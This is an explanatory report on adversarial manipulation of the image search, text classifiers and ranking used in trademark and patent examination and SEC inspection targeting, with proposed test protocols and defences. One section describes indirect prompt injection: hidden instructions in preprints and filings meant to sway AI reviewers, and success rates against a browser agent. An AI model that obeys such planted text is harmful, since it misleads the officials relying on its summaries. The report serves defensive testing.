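Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack moves the embedding anywhere far from where it started, which can produce a suspicious list of results. In *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018), one version of the attack made a search with an altered photograph of a building return pictures of dogs. An examiner who searched for a fox and got fifty tractors would probably try another search. A targeted attack moves the embedding towards a picture the attacker has chosen. The roaster could aim for a group of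 foxes that look nothing like its own, and the examiner would see a plausible page of harmless foxes. A targeted attack is harder because it must move the embedding in a specific direction.

### Experiments on earlier image searches

Many of the published experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and used networks that newer models have largely replaced. Their exact figures are out of date, but the experiments are still useful for comparing attackers with different levels of access.

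An attacker who knows the network can make its search results much worse. Li and colleagues computed a single noise pattern that an attacker can add to any picture. They trained it on 1,691 photographs and tested it on searches for buildings in Oxford and Paris, using two versions each of three networks. Their main measure was mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant pictures rank first. In one test on the best of the six versions, the score fell from 86.2 to 31.7. Across all the tests, this version's scores fell by an average of 68%. A filing service could compute such a pattern once and add it to every client's logo.

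The pattern lost most of its effect on a network with a different design, where scores fell by only 8% to 24%. Attackers who knew the design but not the network's learned weights could lower scores further by training a substitute model to imitate the search's rankings. In two such tests, scores fell by 40% and 45%.

Tolias and colleagues found an even sharper difference. To protect the privacy of people who search by image, they altered a photograph of a flower until it retrieved the same results as a photograph of a landmark. This worked almost perfectly when they knew the network and how it processed images. On the Paris photographs, the altered flower's mean average precision was at most 0.2 points below the landmark's 41.3. When they computed the alterations on two networks together and tried them on a third, the attack almost completely failed, with the altered flowers scoring 6.6 and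 the landmark photographs 54.0.

A trademark applicant's task is harder in one respect, because the altered logo has to look untouched. The flower only had to look different from the landmark, so Tolias and colleagues set no penalty for visible distortion in most tests. The applicant's task is easier in another respect, because it only requires avoiding a match with one earlier mark, rather than reproducing the results of a particular picture.

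*Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt at a black-box attack on JD SnapShop, a large online retailer's image search that returned 50 products for each picture. The researchers aimed to reverse the order of the second to fifth products while keeping them all on the list. In one demonstration they succeeded with 200 queries in about 170 seconds, without changing any pixel by more than 1/255.

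For Zhou and colleagues, a product that vanished from the list was a failure, but for a trademark applicant it would be a success. They describe how many of five chosen products usually stayed among the 50 results at different budgets:

| Largest change per pixel | Chosen products still on the list |
|---|---|
| 2/255 | Nearly all |
| 4/255 | One to three |
| 8/255 | One or none |
| 16/255 | Almost none |

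These informal trials made 50 attempts at each noise limit, using random search, which tries one random pattern after another. The service therefore apparently lost good matches even when the noise wasn't computed from its internals. Zhou and colleagues described noise at 16/255 as relatively visible and noise at 4/255 as hard to see.

Microsoft's Bing Visual Search was less sensitive to the weakest noise, perhaps because it prepares images differently. With noise at 8/255 and 100 queries per attempt, Zhou and colleagues got about 73% of the pairs among the top five results into the order they wanted, compared with 50% by chance. Among the top 25 results, they did no better than chance. *QAIR* (2021) reports another query-based attack, also tested on Bing. After 200 queries, its changes to the image were smaller than those rival methods still needed after 10,000.

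Li and colleagues tested their universal pattern on Google Images with 100 photographs. Of the pictures Google returned for the clean photographs, 62.85% were missing from the results for the altered ones. Li and colleagues give no figure for harmless changes, such as resaving the file at lower quality, so it is hard to know how much of this loss the attack caused.

### CLIP and other recent models

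Many image searches now use models trained on far larger collections of pictures, such as the well-known CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested whether such models are harder to mislead. They used the same kind of search for buildings in Oxford and Paris, and an untargeted attack at 4/255 reduced the precision of ordinary CLIP to nearly zero.

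They also used a task close to an examiner's, in which the model decides which of two pictures is more similar to a third. One version of CLIP agreed with people's judgements 87.2% of the time, but its agreement fell to 0% when the third picture's pixel values were changed by at most 4/255 of their full range.

In another experiment, Croce and colleagues used a similarity search to filter out pornography. The filter compared each new picture with 1,500 labelled pictures and gave it the label of the closest match. With ordinary CLIP, it recognised 91.6% of the unsafe pictures. After a targeted attack at 8/255, it recognised 4.2% and labelled 89.0% as safe. A filter that combined three networks into one similarity measure did little better, falling from 95.6% to 5.4%. A version of CLIP trained to resist attacks still recognised 75.0%.

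The attackers in this experiment knew the model but not the 1,500 labelled pictures. Croce and colleagues consider this realistic, since many searches use public models such as CLIP. They also attacked a filter that runs a separate classifier on CLIP's embeddings. Using only CLIP, they cut the filter's detection of unsafe pictures from 99.6% to 28.2%.

An office that uses a public model is exposed even if its supplier keeps all the additions secret, because the attacker's substitute model is the same network rather than an approximation of it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the USPTO's search uses a public model, but an agency can ask its supplier. The answer probably matters more than anything else the agency could learn before testing.

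### From photographs to logos

None of these experiments attacked a trademark search, and no published test of such an attack is known. The lack of published tests is only weak evidence that nobody has run one, since an office or supplier that found a weakness would have little reason to publish it. *A Multi-modal Neural Embeddings Approach for Detecting Mobile Counterfeit Apps* (2020) describes a similar system, which looks for counterfeit phone apps partly by comparing their icons. The paper says an attacker could probably build images that bypass the search, but it reports no test of this.

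Noise is less useful on logos than on photographs because logos usually have less texture to hide it. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to add noise that was hard to see, and it tended to put the noise in textured areas and along edges instead of in plain backgrounds. The roaster's fox may be three flat shapes on white, without the texture that covers almost all of a cathedral photograph. Noise at 4/255 is faint on a white background, but anyone who turns up the contrast will see it.

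An attacker also has fewer ways to alter a logo in pure black and white, because a white pixel can only get darker and a black one can only get lighter. In the weighted-sum example, about half the pixels of such a logo could not move in the direction that helps the attacker, so the largest possible change in the score would fall from 1.57 to about 0.78. If an office's drawing rules allow only pure black and white for marks that claim no colour, no pixel can change by 4/255. The attacker would have to turn whole pixels from black to white or back, most plausibly along the outline of the fox.

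Resizing and compression can remove noise by accident. In one of Tolias and colleagues' tests, the altered picture scored 1.9 points below its target at the original size and 20.7 points below when the search first shrank pictures to 512 pixels on the longer side. When they included blurring in their calculations, the second gap narrowed to 11.9 points. Li and colleagues found that a pattern cut one network's scores by 17% when prepared for a single size and by 57% when prepared for a range of sizes.

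An agency should not count on resizing to stop an attacker who plans for it. Attackers who rely on repeated queries do not need to plan for it, because every result they get already reflects the service's resizing and compression.

### Restyled logos

Someone can alter a logo by redrawing it instead of adding noise. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on real logos, using detectors of phishing sites, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. One detector, Phishpedia, finds the logo on a page and compares its embedding with those of known brands. It raises an alarm if the similarity reaches 0.83 and the web address does not belong to the brand.

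Ji and colleagues took the logos of 110 brands and altered them in ways they had seen on real phishing sites. In separate tests they added computed noise. They then paired the pages with lookalike web addresses and counted how many Phishpedia detected:

| Change to the logo | Share of pages detected |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7% |
| Flipped | 64.0% |
| Noise from projected gradient descent | 58.3% |
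| Capital letters changed to small ones, or the reverse | 35.6% |
| New font | 34.7% |
| Blurred | 32.2% |
| New colours | 17.9% |

Changing a logo's colours disrupted matching far more than adding noise did. Noise computed on one network often works poorly against another, so the table is stronger evidence that restyling works than that noise fails. Phishpedia also counts a match only when the similarity score reaches a fixed threshold. If new colours lowered a logo's similarity to the original from 0.95 to 0.78, Phishpedia would miss it, but a search that ranks results by similarity might still list the original first.

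Recognising the words in a logo can help match an altered version to the original. When a phishing site displayed the name Facebook in capitals and a different font, Phishpedia gave the logo a similarity score of 0.78 and missed the site. A related detector that also reads text gave the logo a score of 0.92.

Ji and colleagues also examined 1,000 real phishing pages that Phishpedia had missed. In 73.6% of them, the logo was absent, obscured or visibly different from the reference, sometimes only because the page used an old version. In the other 26.4%, the logo looked similar to the real one. Many of these logos had similarity scores between 0.6 and the 0.83 threshold, and Ji and colleagues suggest that some attackers may have tuned them to stay under it. But the same pattern would appear if the detector had narrowly missed those logos by chance.

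Small additions can also mislead a search. In *Adversarial Sticker* (2021), adding a small sticker to a picture of jeans made a clothes search return jackets. An extra leaf or star in a logo might have a similar effect without looking odd.

A redesign that ends the confusion between two brands is honest adaptation. The agency should therefore worry only about changes that move a logo's embedding a long way while shoppers still see the same fox. Changing the colours is an obvious candidate, since a green fox in a cup would probably remind people of an orange one.

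### Logos that a search misses anyway

An image search also misses many similar logos that nobody has altered. One reason is that most image models learned to recognise objects. *A Large-scale Dataset and Benchmark for Similar Trademark Retrieval* (2017) argues that such models suit trademarks poorly because many marks are abstract. It adds that people disagree about similarity, partly because they differ in education, religion and hobbies.

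Yavuz and Kalkan (2022), in *Segment Augmentation and Differentiable Ranking for Logo Retrieval*, searched about 413,000 logos from real companies for marks known to be similar to their query logos. A standard network with no special training on logos had a recall of 53.6% within the first eight results. Their best method raised this to 64.0%.

The reported average position of the similar logos, as a fraction of the whole collection, was 0.102 for the standard network, or about 42,000 places down the list. A few logos ranked very far down can raise this average, but examiners would still miss those logos because no examiner scrolls that far.

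The standard network did worse on logos that contain text. A model can rate two otherwise unrelated logos as similar because both contain a line of lettering. *Component-based Attention for Large-scale Trademark Retrieval* (2018) tries to correct for this by lowering the similarity of two logos according to how much text they contain.

Newer models may well do better than these, but even a good search will miss some conflicts when the applicant hasn't altered the logo. If the agency counted only the misses after an attack, it would wrongly attribute these to the attack too, so it has to run the unaltered logos through the search first.

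### A test protocol

The test needs a sample of known conflicts, each pairing a refused logo with the earlier mark that the examiner cited against it. Refusals cover only the conflicts that examiners found, so the agency should add some that they missed and that the owners of earlier marks later proved in an opposition or in court. With 400 conflicts and a recall of about 80%, the margin of error is roughly 4 percentage points.

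The testers should work on a private copy of the search that contains the whole register. In a copy with only 10,000 marks, few other marks would be similar enough to the altered logo to push the earlier mark off the results list, so the attacks would seem weaker than they are.

Testers then try the same logos with different levels of access:

- With full access to the model, they compute noise directly. This gives the worst case.
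- With a public model such as CLIP, or a related product from the same supplier, they compute noise on the substitute and see how much of it transfers.
- With queries only, they get a fixed number of attempts per logo. The 200 in the published experiments is a reasonable start.
- With no access at all, a designer restyles the logo by hand.

For the noise, budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 would match the published experiments. Random noise of the same strength serves as a control. For restyling, the test could start with a program that Yavuz and Kalkan used for training, which divides a logo into its separate shapes and then recolours, rotates or removes some of them. Every altered file should go through the office's normal intake, including any resizing and compression, before it reaches the search.

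A vulnerable model can appear robust if it is tested with a weak attack. To check for this, Croce and colleagues increased the amount by which the image could be changed until the attack succeeded every time. An attack that still fails when it can change the image almost without limit is probably faulty. They also ran the attack for more rounds and tried another that relies only on querying the model, to see whether either was more effective.

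People then check the altered logos without knowing which attack produced them. For noise, they compare the altered logo with the original and say whether it looks unchanged. For a restyled logo, they say whether they would still cite the earlier mark against it. The testers discard logos that fail, since an examiner would notice the first kind and the second kind no longer conflicts with anything. (How reliably people notice altered images is a separate question, which matters for human review.)

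The main result is the fall in recall within the number of results that an examiner reads. The office has to find out what that number is, for example from its search logs. Suppose examiners read 50 results and the test of 400 conflicts produces these invented figures:

| Version of the logo | Earlier marks in the first 50 results | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 320 | 80% |
| Random noise, 4/255 | 316 | 79% |
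| Noise computed with full access, 4/255 | 20 | 5% |
| Noise computed on a public model, 4/255 | 260 | 65% |
| Restyled by a designer | 200 | 50% |

The testers should repeat the test with the altered logos stored in the database and the earlier marks used as queries. They should also give examiners the conflicts that the image search no longer found and count how many the examiners find by searching design codes or words.

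These results can replace the guess in the roaster's calculation that an altered drawing had a 60% chance of pushing the earlier mark out of the search results. Noise computed on a public model removed 60 of the 320 earlier marks that the search had found, or 19%. With the other two chances unchanged at 20% and 50%, the roaster's overall chance falls from 6% to 1.9%, and the value of the attempt falls from $1,800 to about $560. Even with full access to the model, the attempt would be worth only about $2,800, less than the specialist's $5,000 fee.

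Restyling removed 120 of the 320, and a designer charges much less than the specialist. But the roaster wants this exact fox, so a restyled one is worth little to it. The filing service is in a better position because, if it can alter logos for $5 per client, noise computed on a public model would be profitable even at a 1.9% chance of success.

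## Testing text classifiers and document search against altered filings

A computer can darken a pixel too slightly for anyone to notice, but when it replaces "container" with "vessel" in a patent application, a reader sees the new word. Someone who alters text therefore usually relies on the new wording looking ordinary.

In experiments on text, the perturbation budget is usually a number of changed words, and experimenters need further rules to keep the altered text believable. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) reviews attacks that paraphrase sentences, swap in synonyms or misspell words. The paraphrases and synonyms are supposed to preserve meaning and grammar without arousing suspicion, but these aims can conflict. For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but would stand out in a modern filing.

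Attackers also have to search differently with text than with images. A gradient shows which way to adjust a pixel, but following it from one word rarely leads exactly to another word. Most attackers try substitutions and keep the ones that help. If every word of a 100-word abstract had five plausible substitutes, there would be 500 ways to change one word and about 20 million ways to change three. A computer can score all 500, but for three words it needs a method that skips most of the possibilities.

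In a patent application, replacing a word with a synonym may also change what the applicant owns. *PATENTWRITER* (2025), a study of language models that draft patent abstracts, gives an example in which a program replaced "a cationic surfactant" with "a cationic wetting agent" in a claim. The new claim still reads well but arguably covers fewer products, because wetting agents are only those surfactants that help a liquid spread.

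### What an applicant could change, and what it could cost

The examples in this table are invented, and the costs are those under US law.

| Change | Example | Office task it could disturb | Possible cost to the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling or characters | QUICK FOX becomes QWYK PHOX | Pseudo marks and word searches | Having to trade under the odd spelling |
| Synonym | "Container" becomes "vessel" | CPC classification, prior-art search | A claim with a different scope |
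| Newly coined term | "Cryo-rotor" for a cold rotating drum | Prior-art search | A refusal because the claim is unclear |
| Padding | Pages on refrigeration plant in an ice cream application | CPC classification, prior-art search | Extra fees, and ideas given away |
| Omission | "Roasted beans", without "coffee" | Class of goods, CPC classification | Protection that misses the real product |
| Text that software reads differently from people | A pattern over a number | Any task that starts from extracted text | Evidence of an intention to deceive |

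An odd spelling does little to help the roaster during examination, because the attorney can pronounce PHOX and marks that sound alike can be confusingly similar regardless of spelling. A missing pseudo mark, like a wrong design code, would mainly affect later searches.

Coined terms are common in honest patents, because inventors make things that have no name yet and the law lets applicants define their own terms. A keyword search for a coined term such as "cryo-rotor" finds no earlier documents, and an embedding model can only estimate the term's meaning from the surrounding words. The examiner can search for the application's definition of the term instead, or refuse the claim as unclear if the application doesn't define it.

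Padding can also give ideas away, because whatever a US patent describes but does not claim generally becomes free for others to use. The maker of the ice cream machine could add ten pages on industrial cooling to get a refrigeration code, but competitors could then use any new, unclaimed idea in those pages. Abstracts have little room for padding, since the USPTO prefers them to be no longer than 150 words.

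Applicants can't easily repair omissions after filing. A patent applicant can't add new technical matter, and a trademark applicant can narrow its list of goods but not broaden it. Listing goods in the wrong class also gains a trademark applicant little in law, because likelihood of confusion doesn't depend on class numbers, but it could mislead an examiner who limits a search to certain classes.

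### Lowering a document's rank with a few words

In *One word at a time*, Raval and Verma (2020) tested how far changing a few words could lower a relevant passage in search results. They used three neural rankers (models that score how well a document answers a query) with 240 test questions from WikiQA and 220 from MS MARCO, two collections of questions and passages. For each question, they sampled five relevant passages and 45 irrelevant ones, and altered relevant passages that ranked in the top five.

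They looked for an altered passage *d′* that would

minimise *F*(*q*, *d′*), with at most *c* words changed

where *F* is the ranker's score for the passage and *q* is the question. Their program needed only the ranker's scores. It began with 500 random sets of changes, combined them to make new sets, kept those that lowered the score most, and repeated this for 100 rounds.

One version of the attack could choose any replacement word. A stricter version incurred a penalty for words whose embeddings were far from the original word's. The table gives the average number of irrelevant MS MARCO passages, out of 45, that overtook the altered passage:

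| Ranker | One word, free choice | One word, close substitute | Five words, free choice | Five words, close substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMM | 0.9 | 0.04 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Duet | 8.1 | 0.4 | 14.6 | 1.7 |
| KNRM | 11.5 | 6.2 | 21.4 | 11.2 |

When it was free to choose any word, the attack could lower the rank of every relevant passage by changing one word. Replacing a random word with its nearest neighbour lowered the rank of about half to two thirds of the passages, but hardly ever by five places or more, so most of the attack's effect came from searching for the right word.

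The columns for close substitutes matter more to a patent office, because an applicant is held to the new wording. Allowing only close substitutes removed nearly all of the effect on two of the three rankers. KNRM remained vulnerable, so an office can't assume its own ranker is safe just because close substitutes failed against another.

Raval and Verma report that passages with one changed word still had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to the originals, which they treat as evidence that the meaning survived, though some of their examples suggest that it did not. In a passage about how often the US Constitution has been amended, the program replaced a word with "allowing".

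Embeddings are a poor test of meaning because, without correction, a model may give nearly identical embeddings to two sentences that differ only in "shall" and "shall not". *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration* (2026) tested searches of legal text with trap passages, in which an edit to a single token (a word or part of one) reversed the meaning. The trap appeared among the first ten results in about 81% of 194 cases. A correction to the embeddings, trained on these same cases, kept out all but one of the traps, and all but three after a mild rewording.

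Raval and Verma altered the stored passage, but a patent applicant who wants to hide an earlier patent can't edit it and has to alter the new application, which serves as the query. Their program also scored about 50,000 versions of each passage. An applicant can't do that with a search tool that only examiners use, and would have to test versions on a substitute model and hope that the results also work on the examiners' tool.

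### Raising a document's rank

*Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) uses three attacks that move a document up the search results instead of down. PRADA replaces important words with synonyms. PAT adds a few trigger words to the start of the document. IDEM has a language model write sentences that connect the document to the query, then inserts the one that raises the document's score most while still fitting the text.

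All three practise on a substitute model. For each of 3,489 queries, Chen and colleagues picked a passage that the target model had ranked between 51st and 1,000th, and counted how many passages rose after the attack:

| Attack | Passages that rose | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms (PRADA) | 3,255 | 93.3% |
| Trigger words (PAT) | 3,338 | 95.7% |
| Connecting sentences (IDEM) | 3,472 | 99.5% |

A rise of one place counts the same as a rise of 500 in these shares, so they are less alarming than they look. Chen and colleagues warn that PRADA's gains can be so small that they may disappear when the same model runs on a different computer.

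An applicant could hide a patent that should block the application by getting other documents ranked above it. If that patent ranks 20th and the examiner reads 50 results, 31 harmless documents would have to overtake it. Most attackers would not know the examiner's query, but an applicant writes it in advance if the search uses the application's abstract. Each decoy would have to be a published patent document, which costs money and usually takes about 18 months to produce. Decoys written to resemble the abstract could also count as prior art against the application. The attack therefore does not seem worth the expense and risk for an applicant. It would be cheaper for a company that already publishes hundreds of similar applications a year, but such a company might crowd the results without meaning to.

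*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) divides these attacks into edits to existing text and insertions of new text, and applies them to search models and rankers. An agency should test against both kinds of attack, since a model that tolerates misspellings may still give too much weight to an added sentence.

### A spam filter that held up

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to separate spam text messages from ordinary ones. It classified 98.75% of 558 test messages correctly. They then altered a few spam messages in three steps, replacing some letters with digits ("netw0rk"), adding stray spaces and appending a polite closing phrase. The model still caught every altered message whose original it had caught.

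For one message, replacing characters had the opposite effect. It raised the spam probability from near 0 to near 1, so the filter caught a message it had originally missed. When Hummel and colleagues cleaned up the text before classification, the filter missed the message again, which shows that text clean-up can also make detection worse.

The researchers conclude that vulnerability depends strongly on whether the input is an image or text, because noise cut the accuracy of their digit-recognition model from 98.63% to as little as 0.41%. The comparison is unfair to images because they computed the image noise from the model's internals but chose the text changes in advance, without looking at the model's response. Random noise is more comparable to preset misspellings, and it also has little effect on image models. The text result shows that preset alterations can fail, but it gives no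 reason to expect that a search for the most effective alteration would fail.

### Recent studies of patents

The three recent studies discussed here tested models on patents, but none altered a filing to mislead an office's classifier or search. *Is It Novel and Why?* (2026) comes closest. It covers models that predict whether an invention is new, and includes an adversarial test set made by filtering for cases on which easy shortcuts fail. Language models performed consistently on this set, while classifiers trained for the task had relied on spurious correlations, which are features that happen to accompany the right answer but aren't the reason for it.

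An applicant trying to fool the classifier would look for such a correlation. If a classifier had learned to associate long technical names with novelty, a longer name could raise the score of an old idea. An agency can use this kind of test to find weaknesses before anyone writes an altered application.

*Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) compared 22 embedding models on prior-art search, classification and clustering. Its search test had 46,069 queries and used citations between patents to determine which documents were relevant. The title, abstract and claims together were the best input in nearly every case. Combining the embeddings with keyword search improved results modestly but consistently.

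These accuracy findings also bear on manipulation. An applicant can reword the abstract and lose almost nothing, because it doesn't define what the patent protects, but rewording the claims may give up some of that protection. A model that also uses the claims is therefore harder to mislead, as well as more accurate.

*PATENTWRITER* also tested language models on patent claims with typing errors and substituted words, to imitate careless users. It measured how well the models draft abstracts, so it doesn't show whether the same errors would mislead a patent office that classifies or searches the claims.

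### Text that people and software read differently

Software must convert a scanned page to text before a classifier can use it. This step, optical character recognition (OCR), relies on a neural network that processes images, so an attacker can use image-attack methods to make the software output a different word while the page looks the same to a person.

Ordinary noise is easy to see on a white page. In *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, Chen and Xu (2020) therefore confined the noise to an area shaped like a watermark, which readers are used to ignoring. Their program followed the gradient towards the text they wanted the OCR system to output, like a targeted attack on an image search.

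The researchers knew the internals of the network, an open-source system for Chinese that distinguished 5,989 characters, and tried 158 pairs of original and target text. They report a high probability of success. In one demonstration, they changed what the software read on a page of a listed company's annual report, while the page still looked natural. Some of the altered images also misled Tesseract, a widely used OCR program, though they were made without access to its internals.

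An office can avoid much of this problem by receiving documents as machine-readable text, which needs no OCR. Since January 2024 the USPTO has charged extra for most new patent applications that do not arrive as word-processor files. Older documents and scanned evidence still need OCR. Word-processor files can also contain white letters on a white background or notes that don't print, and extraction software may copy these along with the rest of the text.

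A trademark drawing is an image even when it consists mostly of words. If a coding tool uses OCR to read the letters in a logo, a pattern behind the word KWIK could cause the tool to misread it and assign the wrong pseudo mark. The applicant also types the words of the mark into the form, so the office could compare them with the OCR output.

### The securities regulator's model

Outside trademark and patent examination, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) uses a text model to help choose which investment advisers to inspect. Advisers file Form ADV, which describes their business, fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary history, partly in free text. The SEC oversaw more than 13,200 advisers at the end of 2018, far more than it could examine closely.

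Engstrom and Ho described the SEC's model in 2020. The software extracted the text from PDF files and divided it into answers to the form's questions. It then grouped similar documents and flagged unusual ones, possibly with a method that counts words and ignores their order. A random forest then labelled each adviser high, medium or low risk. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to the input and votes for a label. The SEC trained the random forest on past forms from advisers whom examiners had referred for enforcement.

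Selective wording could affect both the grouping and the votes. In a hypothetical forest of 100 trees, 56 vote "high" for an adviser and 44 vote "medium". Nine of the 56 vote "high" because the form contains the word "commissions". If the adviser disclosed the same conflict as "payments from fund managers", those nine might switch, and "medium" would win by 53 to 47. Leaving the payments out would probably work better, but the law forbids advisers from wilfully omitting a material fact from the form.

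The adviser would have to guess which words matter, because the model's feature weights were given to enforcement staff and not to advisers. Staff could also ignore the model, and the SEC's technologists told Engstrom and Ho that a "high risk" label alone often did not persuade them. Staff wanted to know which section of the form had triggered the label. Knowing the section would help them notice an adviser who had merely renamed its commissions.

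There is evidence that companies adapt their wording to machine readers. Machine downloads of US companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Cao, Jiang and colleagues found in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* that companies with more machine readers used less of the language that algorithms score as negative. They linked the change to a word list published in 2011 and to the language model BERT, available since 2018, which suggests that companies were responding to these specific tools. The effect was weaker where litigation risk was higher. The evidence comes from real filings, but the companies were writing for investors' software, and a less negative tone isn't necessarily deceptive.

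A model that also uses records the adviser doesn't write would be harder to mislead. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) measured the difference on social media using the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random bot above a random person (0.5 is guessing). Rewriting the bots' posts to match people's use of links, hashtags, mentions and capitals lowered a text-based model's AUC from 0.842 to 0.785, while a model based on the accounts' behaviour stayed at 0.981. For an adviser, the equivalent of account behaviour might be trading records or clients' complaints.

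It is not publicly known whether the SEC still uses the 2020 model. The law firm Armstrong Teasdale (2025) writes that the agency's examiners analyse large sets of data, including Form ADV, news coverage, tips and complaints, to choose which advisers to examine, so the practice has continued in some form. Neither the SEC's web page on its use of AI (SEC, 2024; last reviewed in October 2026) nor *OMB Memorandum M-25-21 Compliance Plan* (Szczepanik, 2025) names the model. The SEC publishes an inventory of its AI uses, but according to the plan it may withhold some of them, so a model's absence from the inventory would not prove that the agency had retired it.

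### Instructions inside a filing

Szczepanik also reports that SEC staff now use several large language models. When an official asks for a summary of a filing, the software typically gives the model the request and the filing as one stretch of text. If the filing contains a sentence worded like a request, the model may follow it. This problem, called indirect prompt injection, does not affect random forests.

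People have tried planting instructions to AI tools in documents sent to human institutions that were not supposed to be using a model. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that 17 academic preprints, from 14 institutions in eight countries, contained instructions to AI tools to review them favourably, some of them in white or extremely small type. Examiners are in a similar position to peer reviewers, because the person who submits the document wants a good decision from whoever reads it. Nikkei Asia established that authors had planted the instructions, but not that any paper got a better review as a result.

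In August 2025, Anthropic published figures on how often planted instructions succeeded against a version of its Claude model that operates a web browser. In 123 test cases, they succeeded 23.6% of the time without special safeguards and 11.2% with them. Newer models may do better or worse, and a model that only summarises documents has fewer ways to cause harm, so an agency needs figures for its own tool and tasks.

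Language models can also give a distorted account of a document that contains no instructions. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies draft their filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. In a class at the University of Chicago, Bradford Levy has students rearrange the sections of an annual report, without rewriting them, to try to get a more favourable reading from a model. Some models give less weight to the middle of a long document. Rearranging the sections would not affect the word-counting method that may have been part of the SEC's 2020 model.

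To test a tool such as Scout, the assistant available to the USPTO's trademark staff, testers could plant harmless instructions in the visible text, invisible text and attachments of copies of old filings. Each instruction would ask for something easy to recognise in the answer, and the testers would count how often it appeared. They would also have the tool summarise clean copies and copies with reordered sections, and ask someone who knows the case to mark what was missing. Scout may pass such a test easily, but a tool that can write to the office's database needs a stricter one, because it could carry out an instruction before anyone reads its answer.

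### A test protocol for text

The protocol for logos needs three changes when the input is text. Testers need a second control, an honest paraphrase, because some models change their answers after any rewording. They need to test the whole filing, submitting an altered abstract with the original claims. They also need lawyers or patent specialists to check whether the alterations change the meaning.

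Suppose an agency takes 400 old patent applications whose correct CPC codes its specialists have agreed on. One writer paraphrases each application without trying to change its classification. Another rewords each one to move it to a chosen category, and may score 20 versions on a substitute model before picking one. Suppose the classifier is then right on 340 originals, 332 ordinary paraphrases and 308 targeted rewordings. Comparing each application with its own rewording, as *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) does with exam questions, is more precise than comparing two separate samples.

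The fall from 340 to 308 is 8 percentage points, of which ordinary rewording might explain 2. If the net fall of 32 consists of 44 applications that went from right to wrong and 12 that went from wrong to right, the margin of error on the 8 points is about 3.6 points. Testers should also count how many of the 44 ended up in the category the writer intended, since an applicant gains little from a random error.

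To test document search, the agency can follow the protocol for logos, but use the earlier patents that examiners cited against the applications. For trademarks, testers can respell the words in marks known to conflict and check whether the coding tool still adds the right pseudo marks. An experiment that gave manipulated patent applications to human searchers is more relevant to human review than to these tests.

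A program can do part of the check on meaning by rejecting obvious failures, but a specialist has to judge the rest. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) sorts replacement words into different forms of the same word, synonyms in the right sense, synonyms in the wrong sense, antonyms and others. For example, "chill" and "fashionable" are both synonyms of "cool", but "fashionable" has the wrong sense for an ice cream patent.

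### One machine in two wordings

Here is an invented abstract for the ice cream machine:

> In an ice cream machine, a motor turns a hollow drum that contains frozen salt water. Ice cream mix freezes on the outside of the drum, and a fixed blade scrapes it off into a tray.

The second wording puts more weight on cooling:

> An apparatus for refrigerating ice cream mix until it solidifies. A motor rotates a hollow drum charged with frozen brine. The mix solidifies on the outer surface of the drum, from which a stationary blade scrapes it into a tray.

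The testers also make a third version by changing "outside" to "inside" in the original. An imaginary classifier gives these scores:

| Category | Original | Second wording | Original with "inside" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making ice cream | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Refrigeration equipment | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Everything else | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Two patent specialists who haven't seen the scores list the parts in each version, what each part does and how it connects to the others. Their lists for the first two versions are the same: a motor, a drum of frozen salt water, ice cream mix that freezes on the drum's outer surface, and a fixed blade that scrapes the mix into a tray. They also look for a machine that would fit one description but not the other, and find none. The second version passes, so the classifier made an error when it moved that version to refrigeration. The testers discard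 the third version because it puts the ice cream mix in the salt water, even though its scores are almost the same as the original's.

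## Making the model harder to mislead

A defence can look strong because nobody has tried to get around it. If an office blurs every logo before searching, noise designed without the blur in mind may fail, but a specialist who knows about the blur can account for it when designing the noise. The measure of a defence is therefore what it still stops under an adaptive attack, which is designed by someone who knows the defence and works against it.

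An office shouldn't rely on attackers not knowing how its system works. In Route Fifty's *Machines learning evolves, and hackers stand to gain* (2017), the security researcher Tudor Dumitras said that attacks would be hard for someone who could not query a system or see its training data, design or code. He added that assuming attackers are this limited is usually unrealistic, because many government systems rely on open-source libraries that anyone can examine.

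### Cleaning up pictures

The easiest defence is to process every picture the same way before it enters the model. The office resizes the file, saves it again in one standard format and reduces the number of shades, while keeping the original as the legal record. This takes a fraction of a second per file and needs no new model.

Reducing the number of shades suits logos well. Suppose the office allows 16 evenly spaced levels instead of 256, so neighbouring levels are 17/255 apart, and rounds every pixel to the nearest one. A white pixel that an attacker has darkened by up to 8/255 becomes white again. On the coffee roaster's logo, this removes all such noise from the background.

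The fox's orange is less safe. If one of its colour values lies almost halfway between two levels, a change of 1/255 can make a pixel round to the other level, which enlarges the change to 17/255. An attacker who knows the levels could choose such an orange on purpose. Averaging each flat area of colour before rounding would also remove most of this noise, but the attacker could still try to exploit the blended pixels along the edges of shapes.

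Attackers can also account for the office's clean-up when they compute their alterations, as Tolias and colleagues did with blurring. Clean-up can remove thin lines and soft shading from legitimate logos too, so the office should check how it changes recall on unaltered test logos.

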